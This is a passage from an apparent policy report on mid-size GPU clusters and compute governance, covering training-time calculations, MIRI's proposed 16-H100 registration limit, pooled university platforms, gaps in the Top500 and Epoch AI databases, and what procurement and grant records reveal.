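Competition is the most general motive for secrecy. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies may want to keep rivals uncertain about their position, although publicizing a large cluster can also attract investors. A company can get this publicity by announcing its largest cluster, so it has little reason to describe the smaller ones. Mid-size clusters are therefore probably harder to find at large firms than at universities, where a cluster of that size may be the one most worth publicizing.

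Security concerns can keep both military and civilian machines out of public view. Pilz and colleagues report that in the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions because US officials feared military use. The United States put Sugon and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. In 2022 China stopped submitting new systems to the Top500. The sanctions may have made China more secretive, but any effect was uneven. The number of Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues added to their dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. Sugon also announced its Zhengzhou cluster in 2026.

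Export controls give Chinese companies another reason to avoid disclosing their clusters, especially if they hold smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They think even owners of legally imported chips may want to avoid American attention.

High-Flyer's record fits this explanation fairly well. It bought its A100s before the United States restricted their export in autumn 2022, and DeepSeek published the cluster's design two years after the restrictions. Much less is certain about the later hardware. DeepSeek has said it trained its V2 and V3 models on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek also had 50,000 H100s that it could not admit to owning. Baptista notes that Wang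 offered no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the claim.

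## What could a cluster of this size train?

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, a language model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs in just under two months. That is a mid-size cluster by the measure used here, and V3 was close to the best models of its time. Most research clusters are smaller and older, and how much that matters can mostly be calculated.

### Training time

The time a training run takes is the total computation divided by the rate at which the cluster performs it:

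training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a program achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

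At 8-bit precision an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, 1,000 of them perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ in about a million seconds, or 12 days. The same calculation gives the other times:

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
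| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |

The times in the table are optimistic. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours for V3, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the H800s ran at about 15% of their rated speed, which is the same as the H100's at this precision. At that rate, every time in the table would be 3.3 times as long, and 1,000 H100s would need more than a year for 10²⁵ FLOP. Older chips would be slower still. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it is only about a sixth as fast as an H100 running at 8 bits.

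Each column corresponds to a threshold in a law or proposal. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. The two laws apply to models and their developers, so having a cluster that could reach their thresholds creates no duties under them until someone trains such a model.

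The largest training runs are well above the figures in the table. Epoch AI put the largest as of late 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record has probably risen since. That run would take 5,000 H100s more than three years and 1,000 H100s 16 years. But 10²⁵ FLOP was the frontier not long ago. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that GPT-4 was the first model above that level, and that about 30 had passed it by 2025. On paper, the largest mid-size clusters could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under a month.

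### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

The draft agreement sets its limit for clusters far below the size of any of these machines. Governments would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Small clusters might have to move to a larger data centre, where their owners could still use them remotely. According to MIRI, 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, so the limit would apply to individual research groups as well as central campus machines.

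MIRI set the threshold at 16 H100s to fit its limits on training. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, which the draft agreement calls realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which a training run would need approval. They take two years to reach 10²⁴, the level of the ban. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the first rule easily, but breaking the second would be very slow. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the hardware threshold by accident.

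This reasoning is weaker for models that already exist. Many powerful ones are free to download, so the draft agreement separately bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. A small laboratory could manage that, so the limit on cluster size does much less to enforce this ban than the ban on new models.

In April 2026 MIRI added the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit, which matches the memory of 16 H100s, to the draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could divide a training run among many sites, each too small to register. The draft already prohibited this, but the owner of any one site could deny being part of a larger operation. MIRI estimates that, with the memory limit, secretly training a frontier-scale model this way would cost nearly twice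 as much and require five times as many sites.

The memory limit would also cover many older university machines. Under a limit based only on speed, a laboratory could keep 50 A100s without registering them. Now 17 of the 80-gigabyte version exceed the memory limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. The University of Sydney's 108 V100s, from the 2024 Australian count, came to about 14 H100-equivalents, so the original rule would not have covered them. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes, so together they have at least 1,728 gigabytes, and the new rule covers them if they are in one place.

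Critics think the limit of 16 H100s is much too low. A cluster of that size would need about 1,000 years to match the largest training run of late 2025, and nobody has shown that even the model from that run was catastrophically dangerous. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, 64 H100s would still take 25 years. Setting the limit at 64 would spare many laboratories from registering.

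In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI argues for low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. The agreement would also take perhaps one or two years to come into force, and by then the same computation would produce a more capable model. MIRI says it isn't committed to the exact numbers.

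The disagreement is mostly about whether to ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the chip limit follows from that threshold. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach it in six months, so anyone who accepts the ban has a good reason to reject a limit of 64 chips. There is little reason to care about clusters of 16 if 10²⁶ FLOP is considered safe. Enforcement is a separate problem, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

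### Could universities pool their clusters?

CENIC, which runs California's research and education network, reported in 2026 that the National Research Platform, an American federation whose members share their servers, had 82 member institutions and 1,465 GPUs in 126 data centres. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025) gave a similar total of over 1,400 GPUs. In March 2026, California had 1,044 of the platform's GPUs, at more than 20 campuses (Bruch, 2026, *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*). In September, Internet2 (2026), a networking consortium of American universities, announced that it was adding more capacity with Cisco.

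Colleges own the servers, but one central team runs them all. Wuerthwein, in *AI Infrastructure for All*, argues that fewer than 6% of American colleges can afford the staff to run their own. In the next phase, he plans to serve 1,000 colleges over five to ten years, which he estimates would take 10,000 GPUs. This arrangement is convenient for a regulator because one operator can describe the hardware at all 126 sites.

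The platform is much less impressive as a machine for training one large model. San Diego Supercomputer Center's *User Guide* lists eight A100s in San Diego and 144 A10s at each of two other sites, in Nebraska and Massachusetts. An A10 is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so the 288 A10s are equivalent to about 36 H100s. If the platform's other GPUs are between an A10 and an A100 in speed, all 1,465 are equivalent to roughly 190 to 460 H100s. If they could work perfectly as one machine, at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 50 to 125 days.

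Slow network links would keep the platform's GPUs from running as one perfect machine. The A10 servers have connections of 1 and 10 gigabits per second, against 400 for Marlowe's. Researchers have published experiments in training across sites over slow links, but not at the scale of the largest models. MIRI reviewed this work and built a simulator to extrapolate from it to sizes nobody has tried. It amended its agreement in response to the results, but they are still projections. They also concern an operation with tens of thousands of sites, whereas the platform has 126, averaging fewer than 12 GPUs each.

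The draft agreement would cover the platform anyway, because its members have networked their chips to work together. Even a college with four GPUs on the platform would be part of a registered cluster.

### Could a long run stay secret?

On a busy shared machine, a long run would take computing time away from other people. A public status page from UCAR (2026), an American consortium for atmospheric research, covers a partition of 82 servers with four A100s each. In one week of September 2026, users occupied an average of 74 servers and fewer than six were free. Someone using only the free servers would have about 23 A100s and, at 50% utilisation, would need nearly nine years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Taking the whole partition would be much faster, but every other user would notice within hours.

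Some clusters have plenty of spare capacity. CENIC reports that users of the National Research Platform requested an average of 800 GPUs a day in 2025, which left more than 600 idle. A project could have used those without displacing other users and prompting complaints. But the platform assigns every project to a named campus researcher and tracks its GPU requests daily, so a project that grew from five GPUs to 500 would stand out to the operators, though they would still have to ask what it was for.

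Limits on job length are a weaker safeguard, because a program can save its progress and continue in a later job, as long training runs on shared machines routinely do. On a large enough machine, one job may be enough. At the speeds assumed in the table, a job that used all of UT Austin's Horizon for the 48 hours that TACC allows would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than MIRI's ban permits. At DeepSeek's 15%, it would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit. The main obstacle to secrecy is that the staff would know if anyone reserved the whole machine.

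None of this applies to a cluster that belongs to one group. Kitaeff and colleagues found that Australian institutions have both general-use GPUs and GPUs dedicated to particular research groups, and Wuerthwein says the National Research Platform restricts some hardware to its owners when necessary. A company such as High-Flyer can give its whole cluster to one project. There may then be no outside users to notice a run that lasts several months, and only the group's members would know its purpose.

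However, a dedicated university cluster is usually small. A laboratory would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s, and it couldn't use them for anything else in that time. MIRI says that a run this long would be unprecedented and might be detected. Dedicated clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips are harder cases because they could do the same work in weeks. Most of those clusters probably belong to companies.

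### Does this capacity matter?

One argument for ignoring mid-size clusters is that they have little of the world's computing power. American research universities probably have less than 1% of it, even on the high estimate given earlier. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, about the size of the largest in early 2025, could complete that year's biggest training run in a month. A regulator with limited staff would learn far more about frontier AI from a dozen such sites than from a thousand campus machine rooms. At the optimistic speeds in the table, clusters below about 320 H100s still can't reach even the EU's figure of 10²⁵ within a year.

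In the draft agreement, MIRI rejects the use of shares altogether and argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a single dangerous system anywhere could be catastrophic. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability level has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could then do the training in 12 days instead of three years.

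Large companies would benefit from the same savings, so research clusters wouldn't catch up with them. A cluster that is always years behind the frontier matters little if the danger is that someone will gain an advantage over everyone else. It may also matter little if defenders with better models can block whatever an older one can do. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, a four-year lag only delays the problem. MIRI takes this last view and expects some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker.

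Under the thresholds now in law, there is a stronger case for ignoring most mid-size clusters than for watching them. The exceptions are clusters with more than about 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in months. Under MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost any cluster with more than 100 H100-equivalents already matters.

MIRI's own limit would also become less effective as training needs less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, then after two years fewer than two H100s could do what 16 do today, and a register of clusters would have to include individual workstations to give the same protection. The draft agreement accepts that monitoring would eventually fail for this reason, so it would also restrict research into more efficient training. A government that wanted the register without the research restrictions would have to keep lowering the limit or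 accept that the register covered less of the risk each year.

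## What do public lists of supercomputers leave out?

A government that wanted a register of clusters would probably start with existing lists. The best known, the Top500, has ranked supercomputers since 1993. It depends on someone choosing to submit each machine, and its speed test suits climate models better than AI. Epoch AI's database avoids both problems, but its minimum size excludes most research clusters.

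### How a machine gets onto the Top500

TOP500, the project that compiles the list, publishes a new edition every June and November. Anyone can create an account on its website and submit a machine, including non-owners such as the manufacturer. For the November 2026 edition, new machines had to be submitted by 24 October and installed by 1 November.

The submission needs a score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large system of linear equations. For n equations with n unknowns, HPL fills a square table with n² numbers and splits it into two triangular tables, which let it work out the unknowns one by one. This takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the score is:

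HPL speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ running time in seconds

Owners usually choose a system of equations large enough to nearly fill the machine's memory, because chips spend less time waiting for data on a larger problem. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, solved about 37.6 million equations, according to the data file that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish with the ranking. That takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflops, the run would have taken four and a half hours and, at 42 MW, used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

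Every operation in the benchmark must use full 64-bit precision. The rules ban using algorithms that need fewer operations, solving the equations at lower precision and then correcting the answer, and using software to imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. These bans keep scores comparable between very different machines, but they prevent AI chips from using the arithmetic they are best at.

TOP500 cross-checks submissions against other sources. It also picks a random sample of the 500 systems and asks whoever supplied the information for direct contact with the site. This gives a reasonable idea of how reliable the list is overall, but the routine checks don't include visiting the site or counting its chips. The maintainers can remove any machine without giving a reason. They exclude systems built mainly to score well on the HPL benchmark, and they limit machines at a manufacturer's own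 sites to 5% of that manufacturer's total installed performance. This limit could keep out a real cluster, such as one that Nvidia runs for its own engineers.

A submission includes the manufacturer, model, site, country, year of installation, type of customer, processors and memory. The published entry adds the measured speed, the theoretical peak and, for some machines, the power draw. These details would be a good start for a regulator, provided the owner uses its real name. The main gap is the number of GPUs, which an outsider has to work out from the count of "cores", as in the earlier case of "AI company J".

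### How many GPUs it takes to get in

The 500th system on the November 2026 list runs at 2.857 petaflops, up 7.3% from June, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). We can convert that into a number of GPUs by comparing it with Microsoft's Eagle, a listed machine that uses H100s. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) gives Eagle's score as 561.2 petaflops and its core count as 2,073,600.

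The Next Platform (2025) explains that the core counts include a GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that do its arithmetic. An H100 has 132 of them. The rest is division:

- A server with two 48-core processors and eight H100s has 96 + (8 × 132) = 1,152 cores.
- Eagle therefore has 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s.
- Each H100 contributes about 39 teraflops to the score.
- At that rate, 2.857 petaflops takes about 73 H100s.

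The Swiss supercomputer Alps provides a check. It uses GH200s, each with one H100-class GPU and a 72-core processor, and its 2,121,600 listed cores correspond to exactly 10,400 GH200s. Its score of 434.9 petaflops is about 42 teraflops per GH200, so about 68 would reach the cut-off.

Nine or ten ordinary eight-GPU servers are therefore enough to rank among the 500 fastest listed supercomputers. At the earlier estimate of $43,900 per GPU, 73 H100s would cost about $3.2 million. Stanford's Marlowe, with 248 H100s, should score about 9.7 petaflops, more than three times the cut-off.

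The cut-off is this low partly because so many owners don't submit their machines. The list has only 500 places, so each eligible machine left out makes room for a slower one. If every AI company and university submitted its clusters, the 500th system would be much faster, and many of the research clusters now on the list would drop off. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence of how a machine ranks worldwide.

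Some clusters are too small to make the list. The University of Sydney's 108 V100s have a combined peak of about 0.84 petaflops at 64 bits, less than a third of the speed required. Others were once fast enough but have since dropped off. The slowest system on the June 2026 list had ranked 476th only six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The anonymous Beijing cluster "AI company J", which ranked 467th in June 2024, has almost certainly dropped off by now, whether or not it is still in use. A regulator should therefore search old editions of the list as well as the latest one.

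### Owners who do not submit

The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算*, a Chinese trade analysis, counted 28 by filtering the entries by first appearance, compared with 153 in November 2018. The machines that dropped off the list had been on it for an average of 5.4 years.

China accounts for much of the change. Eastmoney reports that the country had 173 systems on the list in November 2021. Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) puts the current number at 18, compared with 163 for the United States. The count could fall this way without Chinese owners withdrawing any systems, because faster machines from elsewhere push old ones off the list when owners stop submitting replacements. Half of the 28 systems that dropped off in November were in China.

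In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale machines (capable of at least one exaflop) but no longer took part in the list. The list then had four such machines, all in the United States or Germany. Seven months later, the Chinese machine LineShine, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls "previously unlisted", entered at number one. This shows that a Chinese centre could build the fastest machine on the list while almost no Chinese centres were submitting. It doesn't prove that the list had missed LineShine for years, because the machine may have been new. The only new Chinese entry in November was a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and GPUs. TOP500 reported no other big system from China, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

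Some operators outside China also choose not to submit their machines to the Top500. The Next Platform reported in November 2025 that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, boycotts the list. NCSA runs Delta and DeltaAI, which account for the Illinois figure of 1,048 GPUs, or about 750 H100-equivalents. That is roughly ten times the cut-off, so size can't explain their absence. The machines are public knowledge and easy to look up, but an outsider who used only the Top500 could miss one of the largest collections of GPUs at any American university.

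Companies are also dropping off the Top500, which was never a good guide to their research clusters and is getting worse. Eastmoney counted 258 industrial systems on the list in November 2021 and 146 in November 2026. Only two of the 28 new systems were industrial, while research institutes and academic institutions had 12 each and governments had the other two.

### Machines that nobody benchmarks

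Some owners never run HPL, or never run it on the whole machine. On the largest machines one run can take hours, which fits the usual explanation that the test takes computing time away from researchers. On a mid-size GPU cluster, the run itself is short. For example, 73 H100s have about 5.8 terabytes of memory, enough for roughly 800,000 equations, and would solve them in about two minutes at 2.857 petaflops.

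Preparing for an HPL run is probably a bigger burden than the run itself. Staff have to clear every server of other jobs at once, try different settings and find the slow links or faulty chips that lower the score. This is easiest when a cluster is new, and The Next Platform reports that even centres that don't submit results may run HPL while testing a new machine. A condominium cluster that grows by a few servers each year is never all new at once. It may also contain several generations of GPU, and HPL runs poorly on a mixture because the faster chips wait for the slower ones.

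There is no good estimate of how many clusters are missing for this reason. Outsiders cannot tell an untested cluster from one whose owner keeps its score private.

### Chips built for low precision

The 64-bit rule is becoming a bigger problem because chip designers are giving up 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 is an extreme case. Nvidia rates it at only about 1.25 teraflops at 64 bits, compared with up to 67 for the H100, even though it is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits.

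| Hardware | 64-bit teraflops per GPU | GPUs needed for the cut-off | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as measured on Eagle | 39 | 73 | 73 |
| GH200, as measured on Alps | 42 | 68 | 68 |
| B300, rated speed, GPUs alone | 1.25 | 2,290 | 5,200 |
| B300, with help from server processors | 2.5 | 1,140 | 2,600 |

The last row includes the conventional processors in each server. A modern server processor can reach several teraflops at 64 bits, so two of them might contribute as much as the eight B300s they work with, though they would add little to a server of H100s. Both B300 rows assume the hardware reaches its full rated speed. Real HPL runs fall short of that, so the true requirement is higher.

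Even on the lower figure, a cluster of B300s with 2,500 H100-equivalents could be too slow for the list. A university with ten servers of H100s could make the list, but Texas Tech, which has bought B300s, would need well over a hundred eight-GPU B300 servers. Software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic could make up some of the difference in real scientific work, but TOP500 bans it.

This doesn't affect every new chip. Nvidia's B200, from the same Blackwell family, has a 64-bit rating in the same range as the H100's. Eastmoney counted 14 Blackwell machines among the 28 new systems, 12 with B200s and two with GB200s. None had B300s, which fits the calculation, but one small edition can't establish a pattern.

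TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that allows lower precision for most of the work. The ranking differs considerably from the one for ordinary HPL. LineShine, which has no GPUs, is only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, and it falls to fourth place with 7.92 exaflops. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, leads with 16.7 exaflops. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, gains the most, at 24.4 times its HPL score. HPL-MxP is closer to what an AI policymaker wants to know, but its results are also submitted voluntarily.

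The list also includes many machines that a regulator interested in AI could ignore. ServerNews reports that 291 of the 500 systems in November had accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The other 209 rely on conventional processors, and most would be slow at training a large model.

By a rough calculation, the Top500 covers perhaps 1% to 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. All 500 systems together score 19.57 exaflops. If they had the same ratio of 64-bit to 16-bit speed as Eagle, that would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Frontier, an older machine designed for simulation, scores more than twice as much per H100-equivalent, so if all the systems were like Frontier, the total would be about 210,000. The world total had already passed 15 million. Most of the capacity outside the list belongs to large companies, so the list's small share is weak evidence of how well it covers universities.

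### What a search of German universities found

The evidence on that question is better for Germany. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* draws on a late-2025 search of the websites of 102 institutions that offer computer science degrees. The two researchers, from Fulda University of Applied Sciences, were mainly studying teaching, but they also recorded every local cluster they could find and checked whether it was on the November 2025 Top500 list.

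Of the 87 clusters they found, 14 (16%) were on the list.

| Type of cluster | Found | On the Top500 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 processor cores | 10 | 9 |
| 20,000 to 49,999 cores | 12 | 0 |
| 10,000 to 19,999 cores | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 to 9,999 cores | 13 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 4,999 cores | 17 | 0 |
| Fewer than 1,000 cores | 8 | 0 |
| Mainly GPUs | 15 | 5 |

The zeros are an inference. The study lists a total of 14, and nine of them have more than 50,000 cores and five are GPU clusters, so none are left for the other sizes. The categories also add up to 85 clusters instead of 87.

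Among conventional clusters, size explains almost all of the omissions. Nine of the ten largest are on the list and none of the sixty or so smaller ones are, which suggests that German universities generally submit a machine if it is fast enough. The pattern for GPU clusters is less clear because the study doesn't report how many GPUs they have. The ten missing ones may have fewer than about 70 H100-class chips or use older chips, or their owners may never have submitted a score.

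The true share of clusters on the list is probably lower than 16%. A website search finds only clusters that someone has described online, and a central computing service has more reason to publish a description than a laboratory with two servers for its own use. Only ten of the 87 clusters were reserved for particular research groups. The study also counted only clusters that could be assigned to one institution, which excluded shared national machines such as SuperMUC-NG in Munich. These are more likely to be on the Top500, so excluding them lowers the share, but this effect is probably smaller because there are far more small laboratory clusters than national supercomputers.

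Matching the two sources also takes some judgement. TOP500 may list parts of one cluster separately, as it does with the two phases of Darmstadt's Lichtenberg, so a count of German university entries could exceed the number of university clusters on the list.

Germany is also unusually well represented. Of the 124 academic systems on the November 2025 list, about 22 (17.7%) were German and about 26 (21%) were American. The United States has 187 R1 universities, and most of them probably have at least one cluster. Even if each of the 26 American systems belonged to a different R1 university, 161 would have no machine on the list. The real number is probably higher, because some of the 26 are likely to be at national centres.

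### Databases that do not wait for submissions

Epoch AI can list a cluster without its owner's cooperation if there is some public trace of it. Its researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in material from 2019 to 2025, then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out cluster names from the articles. They added machines from the Top500, from GPU rental marketplaces and from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how quickly a system trains standard AI models. They then searched by hand for each candidate's chips, owner, location and starting date.

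This method works much better than a 64-bit speed test for AI clusters, because it counts a cluster of B300s at its full low-precision speed and doesn't require anyone to run a benchmark. But the search terms are more likely to find machines that made the news. The search could easily miss a cluster that a university calls a "research computing facility" and describes only on a help page.

This hardly matters for most research clusters, because they fall below the minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents for clusters built after 2024. Of the six American university systems in the earlier table, only UT Austin's Horizon and Florida's HiPerGator meet the minimum, based on estimated capacity. Harvard's Kempner cluster, at about 900, falls just short. The nine Australian institutions might not have qualified even if they were counted as a single cluster.

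Until the end of 2024, the minimum was lower, at 1% of the leading system's performance. In 2022, when Frontier led with about 14,600 H100-equivalents, the minimum was about 150. The database can therefore include a fairly small cluster from 2022 but omit one five times as large from 2026. A count of entries by year would show mid-size clusters disappearing after 2024 only because the rule changed.

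Counting entries in Epoch AI's database can also overstate the number of existing clusters. If an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of its chips, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one. This preserves the cluster's history, but a user who ignores the links will count the same cluster twice. The database also includes planned clusters, labeled so that users can filter them out.

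Epoch AI's estimate that it covers 10–20% of capacity refers to early 2025. It depends on comparing the clusters in the database with estimates of how many chips of each type exist and how much computing the large companies have. The results vary enormously:

| Hardware or owner | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
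| Nvidia chips made for China | about 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon Web Services | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

The average for eight large companies is 15%, in the middle of the overall range. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but these percentages can't be used to estimate how many research clusters are missing. They measure computing power, not the number of clusters, and new clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents are excluded by design.

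The Chinese figures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 10–20% of China's 16-bit computing capacity between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, based on a national total from the market researcher IDC. Yet the database includes only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia made for China. Both figures can be right if most of the Chinese capacity in the database comes from other chips, such as A100s or Huawei's processors. IDC's total may also be too low, in which case the real coverage is below 10%.

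Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 1,400 chips would appear as 1,000 and one of 1,600 as 2,000. It does this to avoid losing its sources. According to Epoch AI, China reportedly became less open after American think tanks drew attention to its public information, and owners who recognised their own machines in the database might remove what they had published. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

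A regulator can still use the anonymous entries to estimate national totals, but not to find or contact an owner. The same problem could arise with any public register built from owners' web pages. Universities would probably react less than Chinese companies worried about sanctions, but they could react more if being listed led to inspections or paperwork.

The State of AI Report's Compute Index fills some of the gaps. It includes the two machines at NCSA, which boycotts the Top500, and gives their size in GPUs instead of cores. It also covers clusters too small for Epoch AI's current minimum. Like Epoch's database, though, it relies on published numbers. MLPerf adds little for universities, because most of its results come from companies that sell chips, servers or cloud services and want to show how fast their products are.

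Research papers, another of Epoch AI's sources, can contain details that are missing from public lists, as DeepSeek's paper on Fire-Flyer II does. But DeepSeek published that paper to explain an engineering achievement, and a laboratory with 100 ordinary GPUs has no such reason to describe them in as much detail.

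## What can procurement and grant records show?

Buying a cluster creates records of the budget approval, the choice of supplier and the delivery, even if the laboratory never describes the cluster in public. At a public institution, anyone can read some of these records. They can reveal purchases far too small for the Top500 or Epoch AI's database. Journalists have used them to find purchases of one or two Nvidia chips at Chinese universities. But most of the publicly available records show a decision to buy, which is weaker evidence than an inventory of the installed hardware.

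### From application to asset register

For a university cluster, the trail usually looks something like this:

| Step | Who holds the record | Public? | Chips named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application and budget | University and funder | Rarely in full | Often |
| Grant award | Funder | Usually, for public funders | Sometimes, in the summary |
| Tender | University purchasing office | At public universities, above a threshold | Usually, by model or minimum specification |
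| Award notice | University purchasing office | Often | Sometimes |
| Invoice and delivery note | University and supplier | Rarely | Usually |
| Asset register | University | Rarely | Often only the server |

In the United States, the federal government publishes its grants and contracts on USAspending.gov. The NSF also has its own database, which lists the title, summary, amount and lead researcher of each award. Neither shows which suppliers a university paid with its grant. Universities must report grant money that they pass on to research partners, but the rule excludes goods they buy for the project. An outsider can therefore learn that a university won a grant for a GPU cluster without learning which GPUs it bought.

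The asset register would be more useful to a regulator. Under the Uniform Guidance, the federal rules for grants, a university must record the serial number, cost, location and condition of equipment it buys with grant money, and physically check the equipment at least every two years. The rule covers items that cost $10,000 or more, or less if the university sets a lower limit. An eight-GPU server easily exceeds that limit, but the university can enter it as one item under the server's serial number rather than listing each GPU. A gaming card usually costs too little for the rule to apply.

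### What universities have to publish

Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) is the European Union's website for public contracts above a certain value. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (European Commission, 2025) sets the thresholds for 2026 and 2027. For goods and services, they are €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for other public authorities, which include most public universities. At about $1.15 to the euro and the earlier estimate of $43,900 per H100, €216,000 buys five or six H100s. Sixteen would cost nearly three times the threshold, so TED should include almost any mid-size cluster that a public university buys in a single order.

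At many universities, departments buy their own hardware. EU law forbids splitting an order to avoid publication, but a department that is independently responsible for its purchasing can value its contracts separately. Four such departments could each spend about €153,000 on four H100s, and none of the purchases would have to appear on TED, the EU's public procurement journal.

Britain's Find a Tender service has a similar threshold, £207,720 including VAT for bodies outside central government, but some British universities consider themselves exempt because most of their income no longer comes from public funds. Germany also has a scientific review, in which the German Research Foundation (DFG) assesses applications for large research equipment, generally from €200,000 at universities and €100,000 at universities of applied sciences. The reviewers see detailed specifications, but the DFG's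 public database typically lists a short title, the university and a category of equipment.

American universities have no equivalent of TED. State universities advertise tenders on state portals or their own, under rules that differ from state to state, and private universities have no general duty to advertise. A national search would mean checking dozens of websites and would still miss private universities such as Harvard, Stanford and MIT.

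Chinese universities publish records of much smaller purchases than TED requires. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The most expensive chip purchase it describes cost about $123,000, half the threshold at which a European university must publish a notice on TED.

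### Two cards in Xi'an and 616 GPUs at Harvard

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the US Entity List since 2001 because of its missile and military research, made that purchase. The university posted the result on its website on 21 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026), the notice lists two H200 cards for the School of Management, the exact card version, a price of 437,350 yuan each and the supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

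The notice is about as detailed as an outsider can expect, but it doesn't show whether the cards arrived, where they came from or which machine they were for. The price would also mislead anyone using it to estimate the number of chips, because it comes to about $61,500 per card, 2.4 times the average 2025 price of about $25,600 for an H100 or H200 chip. A month earlier, Shenzhen University had paid about $36,000 each for three H100s.

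Reuters published its story three weeks after the notice appeared, so finding the notice took at most three weeks. The effort involved is hard to judge because Reuters hasn't reported how many irrelevant records its journalists went through. No published study appears to have traced a whole university cluster from grant to installation and timed the search.

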